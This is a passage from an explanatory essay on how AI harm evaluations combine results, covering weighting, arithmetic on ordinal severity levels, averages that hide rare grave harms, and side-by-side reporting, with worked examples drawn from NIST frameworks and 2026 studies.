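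This is a good compromise if people read the findings beneath the top score. But a company advertising its meal planner would have little reason to publish more than that score, and a buyer might treat it as a pass mark. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification.

### Weights

Anyone who combines several results has to decide how much each one counts, and taking a plain average is a decision to count them equally. NIST plans to explore weighting the items in its index, but no statistical method can establish how many lost refunds should count as much as one lost home.

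Emmerson and colleagues, who tested 18 models on dangerous requests, let readers of their online dashboard choose. Readers can use either the average result or the worst result for each test item. They can also set how much a model's general capability counts against it:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight, from 0 to 1. The result depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on capability at w = 1. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and another has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20. At w = 0 the first model leads 80 to 60, but at w = 0.5 the second leads 69 to 57. The order changes at about w = 0.29.

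An adjustable weight shows readers that the ranking depends on a judgment, but it also lets developers quote the setting that suits them. An auditor who publishes a weighted score should therefore report the range of weights over which the ranking holds, and let affected people comment on the weights before anyone knows the results.

### Arithmetic with severity levels

Harm assessors usually rank severity in levels, such as low, medium, high and very high. The levels have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Numbering them 1 to 4 and averaging the numbers treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to very high.

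Suppose one version of the debt assistant causes ten very severe harms in a month and another causes 45 minor ones. If the severity levels are numbered 1 to 4, the totals are 40 and 45, and the first version looks slightly better. If they are numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, the totals are 10,000 and 45, and the first version looks far worse. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, so the assessors' ratings give no reason to prefer one set over the other.

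*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, scores them at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. An agent scores 25 for confusion or a slightly poor approach that does no harm, 50 for partly harmful behaviour and 100 for fully harmful behaviour. The study uses 50 as a threshold for collecting cases, which requires only that the levels be in the right order. Averaging the scores would be riskier because it also depends on the distances between levels. An agent that was slightly clumsy on every task would average 25, while one that behaved perfectly on four tasks out of five and was fully harmful on the fifth would average 20 and appear safer.

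The ARIA index has a mild form of the same problem. Field testers rated whether the meal planner had given them information that conflicted with their dietary needs, using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If the answers are spaced evenly from 0 to 10, "disagree" scores 3.33, which was the meal planner's published score on this question. A typical tester who answered "disagree" would have reported no conflict but still added a third of the maximum risk.

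An auditor can avoid this by reporting the number of harms at each level, or the share at "high" or above. Amounts with a real unit, such as pounds lost or nights without a home, can be added and averaged. Some risk assessments multiply severity by likelihood, which also requires amounts of this kind.

### Rare, grave harms

Even when the severity numbers are sound, an average can hide a complete failure on a critical part of the score. Suppose a score has four equally weighted parts, one of which is critical. System A gets full marks on three parts and zero on the critical one, for an average of 0.75. System B gets 0.70 on every part, so it ranks below System A. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average in which every part has some weight will rank some pair of systems this way, so changing the weights does not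 remove the problem.

The paper recommends checking first that each system meets every critical requirement, then using a combined score only to rank those that do. For the debt service, a model that gave too many wrong court deadlines would be excluded before anyone compared tone, speed or cost.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%. It scores safety separately as:

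safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

Severity runs from 0 to 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with the worst possible result scores 0.99, the same as one that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with a tenth of the severity. The paper therefore also measures severity separately from frequency, and treats any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

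Taking a maximum at the last step does not solve this if the earlier steps use averages or medians. Suppose all 19 field testers had used the meal planner, nine strongly agreed that it had suggested food they could not safely eat, and the other ten strongly disagreed. The median risk on that question would be 0.

### Showing both kinds of finding

The alternative is to report documented harms and failure rates side by side for each use. If people had checked 2,000 random conversations from each use, the invented company's results for a month might look like this.

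| Use | Harms known | Worst consequence found | Harmful failures in 2,000 conversations | Plausible failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 50 | Lost refund, since repaid | 0 | Up to 0.15% |
| Debt advice | 64 | Lost family home | 10 | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Health questions | 12 | Treatment delayed by weeks | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Screening job applicants | 5 | Lost chance of a job | 40 | 1.4% to 2.7% |

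The known harms total 131, and nearly two-fifths of them are refunds. Screening has the fewest known harms but the highest failure rate, and the auditor should investigate why before deciding what the low count means. If the company had set a limit of 0.5% for debt advice, the sample would be too small to show whether the service met it. But the company already has reason to act, because a family has lost its home.

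*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industry, also favours reporting results separately. Two systems can have the same total score even if one becomes unreliable when its evidence is poor and the other often chooses an acceptable but less useful action.

Reporting results side by side makes two versions of a system harder to compare. Under Greenberg and colleagues' definition, one tree of results ranks at or below another only if its score is no higher at any point in the tree. If an update improved the debt assistant's handling of deadlines but worsened its answers in other languages, neither version would rank above the other. That is reasonable, but applied literally, the rule would almost never rank one version above another. If an auditor tracked 20 independent measures and nothing had really changed, the chance that none would look worse is about one in a million.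 The auditor should disregard changes within the margin of error and decide in advance which measures must not get worse.

A table also has drawbacks. The company might cite only its low failure rate in customer service, and a regulator supervising hundreds of systems can't study every row. A short rule can help with both problems, for example by requiring action when any use exceeds its limit or has a documented harm of very high severity. This produces a decision without combining columns that measure different things.

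NIST's more recent guidance also leaves the design to each organisation. In August 2026, NIST published a draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. In the last stage, the organisation interprets the results together to inform a decision.

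The draft has no standard set of tests that every system must pass. Marks reports that it recommends several complementary evaluations and warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. He wants managers to ask what an evaluation did not test, as well as whether the system passed.

This flexibility suits a model with many uses, but the assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. A company that mainly wanted to cut the cost of answering questions could follow all four stages carefully and never measure what happened to debtors' families. If it carried out a harm assessment before setting its objectives, the table would include a row for those families.
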